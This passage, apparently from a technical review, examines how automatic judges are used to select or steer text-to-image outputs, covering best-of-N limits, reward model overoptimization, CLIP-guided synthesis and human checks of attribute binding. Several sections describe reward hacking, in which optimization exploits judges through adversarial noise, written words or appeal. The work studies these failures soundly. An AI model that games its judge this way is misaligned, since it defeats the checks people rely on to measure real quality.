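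A better generator can therefore beat any amount of selection. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about language models that write programs, with unit tests as the judge. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's attempts that pass the tests, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it gets. In the example with f = 60%, a second generator that binds correctly 45% of the time would do better without a judge than the first would with a judge and unlimited images. But f depends on both the judge and the generator, so it can change when the generator improves.

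The ceiling is lower on hard prompts because p is smaller. With f = 10%, a prompt on which only 5% of images are correct has a ceiling of 33%, not 80%. If half of all prompts have the 33% ceiling and half have the 80% ceiling, images that pass on the first attempt are correct 67% of the time. Images that first pass on the tenth attempt are correct only 41% of the time, because most prompts that still have no pass by then are hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern for answers to math problems. When experts rechecked answers that had passed, they found more false passes among those that had taken more attempts.

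So it can be better to give up early. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct image does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if a pass would be correct more than half the time. In this example, that holds up to the sixth attempt. In their programming experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. When false passes were harmful enough, the best number for weak models was sometimes zero.

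Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio f/t. Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging answers to competition mathematics problems. A single call to a random judge passed 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. The majority of nine calls passed 53.4% and 95.5%, so the ratio rose slightly and the extra calls didn't help. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine calls instead of one raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

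### Graded scores and their tails

When best-of-N uses a graded score, what matters is how many of the highest-scoring images are correct, which can differ greatly from the average.

Let the scores of correct images follow a bell curve with mean 0.2 and spread (standard deviation) 1, and let those of wrong images follow a bell curve with mean 0. As before, 30% of images are correct. The chance that an image with score y is correct is

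p · c(y) / (p · c(y) + (1 − p) · w(y)),

where c(y) and w(y) are the heights of the two curves at y. This is the pass-or-fail formula with the heights in place of t and f.

If both curves have a spread of 1, an image with a score of 2 has about a 39% chance of being correct, and one with a score of 3 has a 43% chance. The chance keeps rising towards 100%, but so slowly that it reaches 80% only at scores above 11, which no realistic number of images would produce.

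If the wrong images instead have a spread of 1.3, some of them score very low and others very high, and the high ones outnumber the correct images at the top of the range. An image that scores 2 has about a 26% chance of being correct, and one that scores 3 has a 14% chance. Both are below the 30% that the generator achieves without a judge.

Iyengar also gives a formula for the chance that the top-scoring image is correct. Applied to the two cases, it gives:

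| Images generated (N) | Equal spreads | Wrong images more spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 34% | 31% |
| 16 | 38% | 24% |
| 64 | 41% | 15% |

In the second case, a little search helps slightly and more search does harm. Yet the two judges would score almost the same on an ordinary test. Given a random correct image and a random wrong one, the first judge scores the correct image higher 56% of the time, and the second 55%. Whether more search helps depends on the tails of the curves, and a test on random pairs contains few images from the tails.

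In practice, selecting the top-scoring answers can work better or worse than relying on pass-or-fail judgments. Iyengar selected answers by a score that combines many judges. On the mathematics problems, the top-scoring answers were correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only passed or failed answers. On the science questions, they were correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single pass-or-fail call.

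### When search makes binding worse

If the judge's scores don't depend on binding at all, the two curves are identical, and the chance of correct binding stays at 30% for any N.

Any score that varies from image to image will rise when search picks the highest-scoring image from a larger set, so a rising score is no evidence of better binding. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and measured the highest score in random subsets of them. For CLIPScore, ImageReward and a predictor of visual appeal that ignores the prompt, the highest score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling added about the same amount.

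Search makes binding worse only if misbound images score higher, at least at the top of the range. Few judges would favour a binding error itself, but many respond to something that can accompany one, such as visual appeal. When Riise and colleagues selected the most appealing of 390 images, the average CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67 and the average ImageReward score from 0.94 to 0.87. Both should have stayed about the same if appeal were unrelated to how well an image fits its prompt. Both are automatic scores, so this doesn't show that binding in particular got worse.

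Preference models also reward appeal where the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore and versions 2.1 and 3 of the Human Preference Score gave higher scores to images with more attractive faces, with every caption tested. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotation instructions put less weight on personal taste.

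Judges may also favour typical-looking subjects. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested for this in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* with 45,400 pairs of generated images. A prompt might ask for a bird on a rock with a tree stump in a certain place. The correct image shows a penguin, an unusual bird, while the other shows a robin with the stump in the wrong place. In other pairs, the error is in a count, a colour tone or an object's position. Contrastive judges, preference models and question-answering judges all frequently scored the wrong image at least as high as the correct one, while people kept closer to the prompt. Automatic measures of image quality were nearly the same for both sets of images, so sharper pictures can't explain the results.

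These results show that a judge can score a typical image with an error above a less typical image that is correct. Search makes binding worse, however, only if the generator's typical images are also wrong more often than its other images. That is likely for the blue banana beside a yellow cup. For "a yellow banana beside a blue cup", the same bias in the judge would improve binding. A benchmark that mixes usual and unusual combinations could therefore show no change on average while binding gets worse on the unusual ones.

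### Measuring search pressure

To compare amounts of search, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It measures how far the selected images have moved from what the generator normally produces. For each possible image, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and average this over the selected images. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

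KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. For N = 64, it is 3.17 nats, so four times as many images add only about 1.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. However large N is, selection can at most make one of them certain, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when each output is very unlikely and no two outputs get the same score.

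A pass-or-fail judge also limits selection pressure, because it gives every passing image the same score. In the first example, with f = 10%, 35.5% of images pass. Selection can at most restrict the output to these images, which amounts to log(1/0.355), or 1.04 nats.

### More pressure on text judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how well the goal is met as search pressure increases. They worked with language models, and because human ratings are expensive, they used the scores of a large judge with 6 billion parameters as the goal. They labelled pairs of texts with this "gold" judge and trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then searched against the smaller judges and recorded the gold score.

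The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller judge's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-N: gain = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d)

α describes the initial benefit of search and β how quickly it wears off. For best-of-N, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger judges and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger generator gained less from search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

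People often describe such results as cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four kinds of this effect, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification.

In the regressional kind, the score is the true quality plus random noise, and search selects partly for noise. If both follow bell curves and the noise has three times the variance of the quality, each extra point of score brings a quarter of a point of quality on average. The noise makes search less efficient but never harmful, so it can't explain a falling gold score.

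The extremal kind occurs when search reaches outputs unlike those the judge was trained on, where scores no longer track quality. For images, such outputs would include pictures with extreme contrast or strange textures. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to this kind.

In the causal kind, the score depends on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose better generators make images that are sharper and more often correctly bound. A judge trained on images from many generators may learn to reward sharpness, but choosing the sharpest image from a single generator won't improve binding.

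The adversarial kind requires a generator that actively manipulates the judge, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking partly to judges reducing many features of an output to one number. Outputs that differ in ways people care about, such as images with correct and swapped colours, can then get the same score.

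### How much search a judge can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality gained by search grows at most in proportion to

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL. The data therefore set a limit beyond which more search brings nothing. They tested this on text with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192, and the predicted dependence on M fitted the peak gains closely. The returns on data are small, since 500 times as many comparisons increase √(log M) by only 40%.

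By this rule, the 798,090 choices behind Human Preference Score v2 would support far more than best-of-64 if all of them were relevant to the prompt, as the model requires. If one in 10,000 were relevant to swapped colours, about 80 would remain, enough for roughly best-of-220. That estimate is optimistic because the model assumes that the labels reflect the goal, while raters' choices partly reflect how attractive the images are.

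The generator also limits what selection can achieve. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) summarizes earlier results showing that the average quality from best-of-N may stop improving as N grows if the generator rarely produces good outputs. If only 1% of images bind correctly, a batch of 16 contains a correct one just 15% of the time, and otherwise the judge can only choose among errors.

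### Images that sampling almost never produces

Best-of-N limits how much it can amplify a judge's errors, because it makes no output more than N times as likely as before. This bound follows from the formulas of Beirami and colleagues. If the generator produces a certain kind of false pass once in a million images, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million, even if the judge gives it the highest possible score.

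Steering by gradients has no such limit. In an idealized case, the starting noise consists of 16,384 independent numbers, and the judge's score is a weighted sum of them. The best of 64 random samples scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Following the gradient changes all the numbers at once, each in the direction that raises the score. The noise has a typical length of 128 (the square root of 16,384), and moving it by a tenth of that length along the gradient raises the score by 12.8 standard deviations. Random sampling would need about 10^37 images to reach that score. Real scores are not weighted sums, but the example shows that many small changes, each hardly noticeable, can add up to an image that the generator would practically never make by itself.

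Neither the generator nor the judge has been trained on such images, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence of its accuracy on these. Steering can also change things the prompt leaves open. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimizing images with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise using a judge's gradient, turned people of various backgrounds into White people when the judge was Human Preference Score or ImageReward.

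Reinforcement learning can also move a generator far from where it started, because each update builds on the previous one. If every round doubles the probability of some rare kind of image, that kind is about a million times as likely after 20 rounds. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, unless training included a penalty on KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in the gold score. A KL of 3 nats can therefore mean different amounts of optimization in the two methods, so a limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

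## Early image synthesis steered by CLIP

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021 and used it to rank finished images from its own generator, DALL-E, which it didn't open to the public. Programmers and artists soon built their own text-to-image systems by taking existing generators that accepted no text and following CLIP's gradient towards images with higher scores. *Generative Search Engines* (Colton, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a search through a generator's latent vectors. By 2022, people had used one version, VQGAN+CLIP, more than 10 million times on commercial websites, according to *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). This was an unplanned experiment in what happens when many people optimize images directly against one contrastive judge.

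### The loop

The systems differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. Start from a latent, usually a random one.
2. Render an image from it.
3. Make many copies of the image, crop each at random, and alter each in other ways, for example by tilting it, changing its colours or adding noise.
4. Compute CLIP's vector for each copy, measure how far it is from the prompt's vector, and average the distances.
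5. Compute the gradient of this average and change the latent slightly in the direction that reduces it.
6. Go back to step 2.

Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds, which took about three minutes on a fast graphics card. To edit an existing picture, they started from that picture instead of random values.

In these systems, only CLIP receives the prompt. The generator has no text encoder of its own that could cause wrong binding, as a faulty one can in Stable Diffusion. The systems do have an image prior, which is anything that limits the images the loop can reach or makes some easier to reach than others.

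Ryan Murdock, then a student, created two of the first systems, Deep Daze and Big Sleep. Ecosyste.ms' *lucidrains / deep-daze* lists Deep Daze as a command-line tool based on his technique. It uses a SIREN, a small network that outputs a colour for each position in the picture. The SIREN starts out untrained, so it contains no information about what real images look like. Murdock told Digital Trends that Big Sleep replaces the SIREN with BigGAN, a Google image generator. BigGAN learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so its images are more natural but less varied. Users can restrict the number of categories further, which the documentation for *big sleep* describes as trading expressivity for stability.

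VQGAN+CLIP uses VQGAN, which represents an image as a grid of entries from a learned codebook. This allows much more varied pictures, but Crowson and colleagues found that the results lacked structure and often contained patches of unwanted texture. They added a penalty on large latent values:

loss = CLIP distance + α · (average of the squared latent values),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The pictures became more coherent.

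*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) uses no trained image generator. It starts with randomly placed curves, typically 256, and uses the gradient to adjust their positions, thickness and colours. Curves can't easily produce fine noise, so the loop has to form larger shapes.

### Noise that scores well

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed that CLIP's score can easily rise without the image matching the text any better. They changed each pixel of a photograph very slightly in the direction that increased its score for a text. The score rose sharply, but the photograph looked almost identical. They then ran the loop without augmentation (the random changes in step 3), starting from a BigGAN image of a dog and using the prompt "A photo of a cat". The score rose again, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

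Their remedy, AugCLIP, is the average score over random variations of the image:

AugCLIP(text, image) = average of CLIP(text, varied image).

A pattern of tiny pixel changes that raises the score of one exact image will usually stop working once the image is shifted, resized or partly covered, while an actual picture of a cat will still score well. With AugCLIP, the loop turned the dog into a white cat. Frans and colleagues saw the same effect in CLIPDraw, which draws with curves. Without augmentation, its drawings scored well but made no sense to people. Crowson and colleagues add that augmentation also helps because the gradient from a single image is very noisy, and averaging over many copies steadies it.

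FuseDream also scores 10,000 random latents, keeps a handful of the best and optimizes a mixture of them, which helps it avoid getting stuck near a bad starting point. It can also generate two images together and paste one into the other.

Liu and colleagues tested systems on 30,000 COCO captions. For each generated image, a model had to pick out the caption that had served as the prompt from among 99 unrelated ones. They ran this test with CLIP and with an older retrieval model that several earlier generators had trained against. The table gives accuracy in percent:

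| | Optimized against | CLIP | Older retrieval model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | neither | 82.84 | 68.58 |
| Big Sleep | CLIP | 91.89 | 28.75 |
| FuseDream (best CLIP result) | CLIP | 98.46 | 66.06 |
| DM-GAN | older model | 65.45 | 91.87 |

All three systems scored higher than real photographs on the model they had optimized against and lower on the other model. On that other model, Big Sleep fell much further below the photographs than FuseDream did, so FuseDream's changes evidently made the improvement more genuine, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

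These results don't measure binding, because the other 99 captions are about different things. Augmentation is unlikely to help with binding either, since a blue cube and a red sphere keep their colours in a shifted or resized copy. Crowson and colleagues also flip copies horizontally at random, a common augmentation that makes some prompts impossible to enforce. If half of the copies are mirror images, a picture and its mirror image get the same average score, so the loop can't favour a mug on the left of a bowl over one on the right.

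### Faults that follow from adding up evidence for words

CLIP's text vectors are close to sums of concept vectors, as the probing experiments showed. If the prompt's vector c were exactly a sum of word vectors c1 to cn, the score for an image with vector v would be

cos(c, v) = (c1 · v + c2 · v + … + cn · v) / (|c| · |v|).

The loop could then raise the score by adding evidence for any of the words anywhere in the picture, or by removing things that match none of them. If we add a fifth number, for plain background, to the toy judge's numbers for red, blue, cube and sphere, the prompt becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). A correct picture with some empty background, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), has a cosine of 0.89 with the prompt. Filling the background with more cubes and spheres in either colour gives (2, 2, 2, 2, 0), which raises the cosine to 1.

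This would explain why objects multiply. Given the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat", CLIPDraw drew many sailboats. When Frans and colleagues added "many sailboats" as a negative prompt, which lowers the score of images that match it, only one sailboat remained. CLIP could therefore detect the difference, but it had too little effect on the score for the original prompt. Cropping may add to the problem, since a crop without a sailboat scores badly and the loop can raise its score by drawing one there. The choice of augmentation does matter, as Crowson and colleagues found that random shifts, rotations and changes of scale reduced unwanted duplicates.

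The prompt "Fast Food" is an even clearer case of words that fail to combine. CLIPDraw drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. For "a painting of a starry night sky", it drew a painterly night sky but added a painter and a canvas.

Clear examples of an attribute spreading over a whole scene are harder to find. Big Sleep's picture of a "flaming dog" blended the flames and the dog unnaturally, and for "a dog near a boat" the basic version of FuseDream made a boat with a dog-like sail. But when Crowson and colleagues edited a photograph with the prompt "Red bus", the bus changed colour and the rest of the scene mostly stayed the same colour. An older editing system, Open-Edit, recoloured the entire picture. The photograph already contained a bus in a definite place, which may have made the task easier than generating a bus from scratch.

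Style words add to the score in the same way. *CLIP Art*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that adding "rendered in Unreal Engine", a phrase that names a video game renderer, could drastically improve the output. CLIPDraw's cat "3D rendered in Unreal Engine" had complex lighting and a blurred background. In the formula, the phrase adds a term that rises with polished lighting, whatever the picture shows, so a higher score for such a prompt doesn't mean that the colours are on the right objects.

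Crowson and colleagues came close to testing the addition directly. They optimized one image for two prompts, "a watercolor painting" and "a baseball game", by averaging the two losses. The result looked much like the image for "a watercolor painting of a baseball game", as we would expect from addition. But a painting style applies to the whole picture, so the combined prompt hardly needs binding.

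### Words written into the picture

CLIPDraw's drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and its drawing for "Third Eye" has scattered versions of both words. The drawing for "Hashtag" repeats the word many times. A negative prompt against words and text removed most of the writing, and faces typical of social media appeared instead.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found the mechanism by examining individual neurons inside CLIP. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activated it most and used gradients to create images that activated it even more, much as the loop uses gradients to raise the final score. Many neurons were multimodal, meaning they respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character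 Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

Goh and colleagues exploited this second neuron by adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog, which CLIP then labelled a piggy bank. They call this a typographic attack. It needs no gradients or access to the network, and OpenAI's summary reports that handwritten text often fooled CLIP too. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) compared photographs containing misleading text with the same photographs after the text was removed, and found that the text still significantly shifted newer models' predictions.

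In CLIPDraw, gradient-based optimization produces a typographic attack without anyone designing one. If writing "Yeti" activates some of the same neurons as drawing one, and a few curves are enough to form the letters, writing the word is an easy way to raise the score. For a compositional prompt, the written words could supply evidence for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" without any coloured shapes. Reinforcement learning later produced a related exploit of a counting reward.

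### Two ways to guide a diffusion model

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) provides the best controlled comparison from this period. GLIDE is a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model that takes the caption as input, so it can generate an image for a prompt without CLIP. Nichol and colleagues tested two ways of making its images follow the caption more closely.

At each step, CLIP guidance adjusts the forming image to raise the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors. Ordinary CLIP was not trained on half-noisy images, so Nichol and colleagues trained a version that was.

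Classifier-free guidance uses no judge. During a second phase of training, the researchers replaced 20% of the captions with empty text, so that the model could also make predictions without a caption. At each step it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without caption + s · (with caption − without caption).

With s = 1 this is the normal prediction. Larger values push the image further in the direction the caption moves it, using only what the generator has learned.

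As they increased the strength of guidance, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more than classifier-free guidance did at the same level of image quality, measured by statistical similarity to real images. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that raise the score without matching the caption better. They therefore asked people to compare pairs of images for COCO captions, collecting 1,000 comparisons for realism and 1,000 for the match with the caption. From the results they computed Elo scores, a rating system known from chess:

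| | Match with caption | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

The differences imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 62% of the time for caption match and 71% of the time for realism, counting ties as half. They would prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69% of the time for caption match, but CLIP guidance barely improved realism.

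The CLIP model that measured the score was different from the one that guided the images. The two had similar designs and shared some training data, and the inflated score carried over from one to the other. So a judge that played no part in the search can still miss reward hacking if it is closely related to the judge that guided the search.

People's preferences are consistent with the suspicion about adversarial examples but don't prove it. CLIP guidance could also have added real evidence for the caption's words while making the pictures uglier, and raters might then have liked them less on both questions. The raters also didn't check binding separately.

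A smaller comparison reversed the ranking. Crowson and colleagues had people rate how well images matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. With the small version of GLIDE that OpenAI had trained on filtered data and released, CLIP guidance averaged 3.3 and classifier-free guidance 2.3, and CLIP guidance did at least as well on every prompt. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6, but it was the researchers' own system, and they chose the prompts, many of them for artistic styles. Still, the reversal is plausible, because classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has learned, and a small model trained on filtered images has learned less than CLIP about many subjects.

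### The judge or the image prior

Reports from these years contain many striking pictures but almost no counts of how often each fault occurred. Frans and colleagues chose most of their examples to illustrate a behaviour. Users of VQGAN+CLIP often reworded their prompts until they liked the result, and some stopped the loop halfway to paint out mistakes, so the pictures they shared are little evidence of how often errors occurred.

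Weak image priors could also explain much of the apparent misbinding. BigGAN learned from photographs labelled with one category each, and Liu and colleagues note that it has trouble with unusual combinations of objects. When FuseDream combined two BigGAN images instead of using one, the prompt "a dog near a boat" produced a separate dog and boat. CLIP still scored the images, so in this case changing which images the search could reach was enough to fix the fault. However, CLIP detects missing or merged objects fairly well. Swapping the colours of a cube and a sphere would hardly change its score, so combining images gives no similar reason to expect the right colours on each.

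CLIPDraw's comparison with direct pixel optimization supports the same conclusion. Both methods used the same judge and augmentation, but optimizing curves produced recognizable drawings, while optimizing pixels produced interesting textures without putting colours and shapes together. The optimizer can also fail, as it did when it didn't turn the dog into a cat. A stronger generator doesn't entirely remove the problem, since unCLIP still put colours on the wrong objects, although in unCLIP, CLIP supplied the image vector as well as a score.

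Using CLIP to score a correct picture of the prompt's red cube and blue sphere would help separate these causes. If the correct picture scored higher than the loop's final image, the loop had failed to find a better picture. If it scored lower, a better generator or optimizer would only make the wrong picture easier to find.

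## Picking the best of many images

OpenAI used CLIP to rank DALL-E's images in 2021, and most of the examples it showed were chosen from 512 candidates per caption. Karthik and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2023). With TIFA or ImageReward as the judge, they found that the selected images were more faithful to their prompts.

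### Searching for a better starting noise

If a sampler adds no further randomness, each starting noise leads to one particular image, so choosing an image amounts to choosing its noise. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for good noises for FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator. Their random search is plain best-of-N. They also tried two local methods, zero-order search and search over paths. Zero-order search makes images from a few noises close to the current one, moves to the noise whose image scores highest, and repeats. Search over paths takes partly denoised images, adds fresh noise to each in several ways, removes more noise than it added, and keeps the versions whose estimated finished images score highest.

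Their judges were CLIPScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score, a small model that predicts how people would rate an image's looks and never receives the prompt. A fourth judge averaged the rankings of these three. On 1,800 prompts from T2I-CompBench, random search chose from 64 candidates at a time, with these results:

| Selecting judge | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
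| No selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |

These are averages of graded scores, so 0.830 doesn't mean that 83% of the images had the right colours.

Picking images by CLIPScore raised the score in every category, although CLIP is poor at telling swapped colours apart. A likely reason is that many of the generator's errors on these prompts aren't swaps. A judge that only checks for evidence of each word can still reject an image if an object is missing or its colour doesn't appear anywhere.

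Selecting for looks did harm. The texture score fell by 0.046, and colour and shape fell slightly.

Ma and colleagues compared the search methods on DrawBench, giving each enough computing for 96 images. With ImageReward as the judge, random search raised ImageReward's own score from 0.97 to 1.58, while the local methods reached 1.50 and 1.49. The researchers had introduced local search partly to limit overfitting to the judge, which they call verifier hacking. But the multimodal model Gemini 1.5 Flash, rating the results out of 100, also gave random search a higher score, 87.1 against 86.2 and 86.3 for the local methods. At this budget, the stronger optimization had evidently not yet reduced image quality much. However, Gemini's rating is only a rough measure of binding because it averages accuracy with four other qualities, such as originality.

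A program can also use the judge's gradient to adjust the starting noise. The gradient must pass through every sampling step, which Ma and colleagues found computationally demanding and, in a test on ImageNet, not clearly better than zero-order search. ReNO reduces the computation by using generators that need only one step. Latent-CLIP, a version of CLIP that scores latents directly, avoids decoding an image for every score. These changes reduce the computation needed for search but don't make the judge better at binding.

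### More candidates and a multimodal judge

Riise and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different kind of generator. Infinity-2B, with 2 billion parameters, builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, choosing a set of discrete tokens at each stage. For best-of-195, the judges included LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters that had extra training in checking images against prompts. T2I-CompBench's own judges again scored the selected images:

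| Category | No selection | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | LLaVA-OneVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

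Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score here too. ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision differed most on spatial relations, where ImageReward barely raised the score compared with no selection and LLaVA-OneVision raised it by 0.10. This suggests that Infinity-2B often made images with the right layout that ImageReward failed to select.

ImageReward had done better on FLUX.1-dev, where it raised the spatial score by 0.07. A judge's usefulness therefore also depends on the generator, presumably because generators make different errors. Small differences in the spatial score may not be meaningful, since Aesthetic Score, which doesn't take the prompt into account, raised it by 0.016 on one generator and lowered it by 0.03 on the other.

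Riise and colleagues also tried beam search. At each of the 13 stages, the program continues the three best beginnings of an image in five ways each, completes all 15 images so that the judge can score them, and keeps the three best beginnings for the next stage. This also produces 195 finished images, but because images with the same beginning share computation, it needs 1,365 runs of the network instead of 2,535. With ImageReward, beam search matched best-of-195 on colour and raised the spatial score from 0.27 to 0.30.

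Making the generator's choices more random produced more varied candidates for the judge. With ImageReward guiding the beam search, the counting score rose from 0.62 to 0.64 and the shape score from 0.63 to 0.65, but the spatial score fell from 0.30 to 0.29. These small changes fit the idea that variety helps only if the judge scores the better candidates higher.

### When the selector and the evaluator both come from BLIP

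Other models supplied all of these scores. T2I-CompBench uses BLIP-VQA for colour, shape and texture, and ImageReward is itself built on BLIP. If both models responded to anything red when the prompt asked for a red cube, selecting with ImageReward would favour the images that BLIP-VQA overrates, and the colour score would rise even if the selected images were no better at matching colours to objects.

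The results for Infinity-2B are consistent with this suspicion. ImageReward beat LLaVA-OneVision by 0.02 in each of the three categories that BLIP-VQA scores. It lost on spatial relations and counting, which the detector UniDet scores, and tied on complex prompts, where BLIP-VQA supplies only part of the score. Riise and colleagues recommend ImageReward for attribute binding. Its much greater speed is a good reason to choose it, but its small lead in accuracy is not, because its shared ancestry with BLIP-VQA could account for that lead.

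The BLIP ancestry doesn't undermine the broader finding that selection raises attribute scores. Selecting with CLIPScore or LLaVA-OneVision, neither of which is built on BLIP, raised all three scores. Scores also improved on GenEval, which has no BLIP component. On GenEval's prompts for two objects in different colours, beam search raised the pass rate from 55% to 74%. People would have to check the images ImageReward chose to learn how much of its own gain is real.

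People rated the candidates in GenAI-Rank, the follow-up to GenAI-Bench with nine images per prompt. Picking the image with the highest VQAScore raised human ratings two to three times as much as picking with PickScore, Human Preference Score v2 or ImageReward, especially on compositional prompts. Human ratings are better evidence than another model's score, but the raters gave one grade for the whole prompt, so the improvement could come from fewer missing objects as well as from better binding.

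### People check each statement in the prompt

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) had people check selected images in more detail. The study compares best-of-16 with reinforcement learning (RL), using the base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version fine-tuned by RL with GenEval's score as the reward. The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording. Of these, 258 combine COCO objects in harder ways than the training prompts did, and 140 use everyday objects that the reward's detector doesn't recognize.

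From 16 base images, the multimodal model InternVL3.5-8B picked the one to which it gave the highest probability of "yes" on VQAScore's question. Two judges that took no part in the selection then checked the results. One, the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other applied GenEval's rules to the boxes found by the OWLv2 detector. Bhatnagar committed in writing to the selecting judge, the number of candidates and the main test before generating any test images.

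When an image counted as correct only if it satisfied both held-out judges, 41.2% of single images from the base generator were correct, compared with 58.8% of selected images and 68.0% of single images from the fine-tuned generator. But whether fine-tuning beat selection depended on the judge. The fine-tuned generator scored 9.6 percentage points higher than selection with the detector judge and 2.0 points lower with Qwen3-VL, so Bhatnagar turned to human judges.

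For each prompt, a labeller judged one selected image and one image from the fine-tuned generator, 796 images in all, without knowing which was which. The screen listed the statements in the prompt, such as "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza", and an image counted as correct only if every statement was true. Bhatnagar decided on this check after seeing the main result, so a second check followed, using a new random draw and a plan fixed in advance. Two labellers independently judged some of the images in each check, and they agreed on 98 of 100 in the first and 130 of 133 in the second.

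People found 70.4% of the selected images correct in the first check and 71.1% in the second, compared with 75.9% and 77.6% for the fine-tuned generator. In a third check, people found 58.0% of single base images correct when no judge had selected them. Selection therefore raised the share of correct images by about 12 or 13 points, but a single image from the fine-tuned generator was still more likely to be correct.

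The average hides large differences between kinds of prompt. These are some of the human results from the first check:

| The prompt asks for | Prompts | Best of 16, correct | One fine-tuned image, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three objects, each in its own colour | 60 | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| A colour and a position | 60 | 48.3% | 85.0% |
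| A position only | 19 | 52.6% | 89.5% |
| Two kinds of object, each with a count | 60 | 36.7% | 18.3% |

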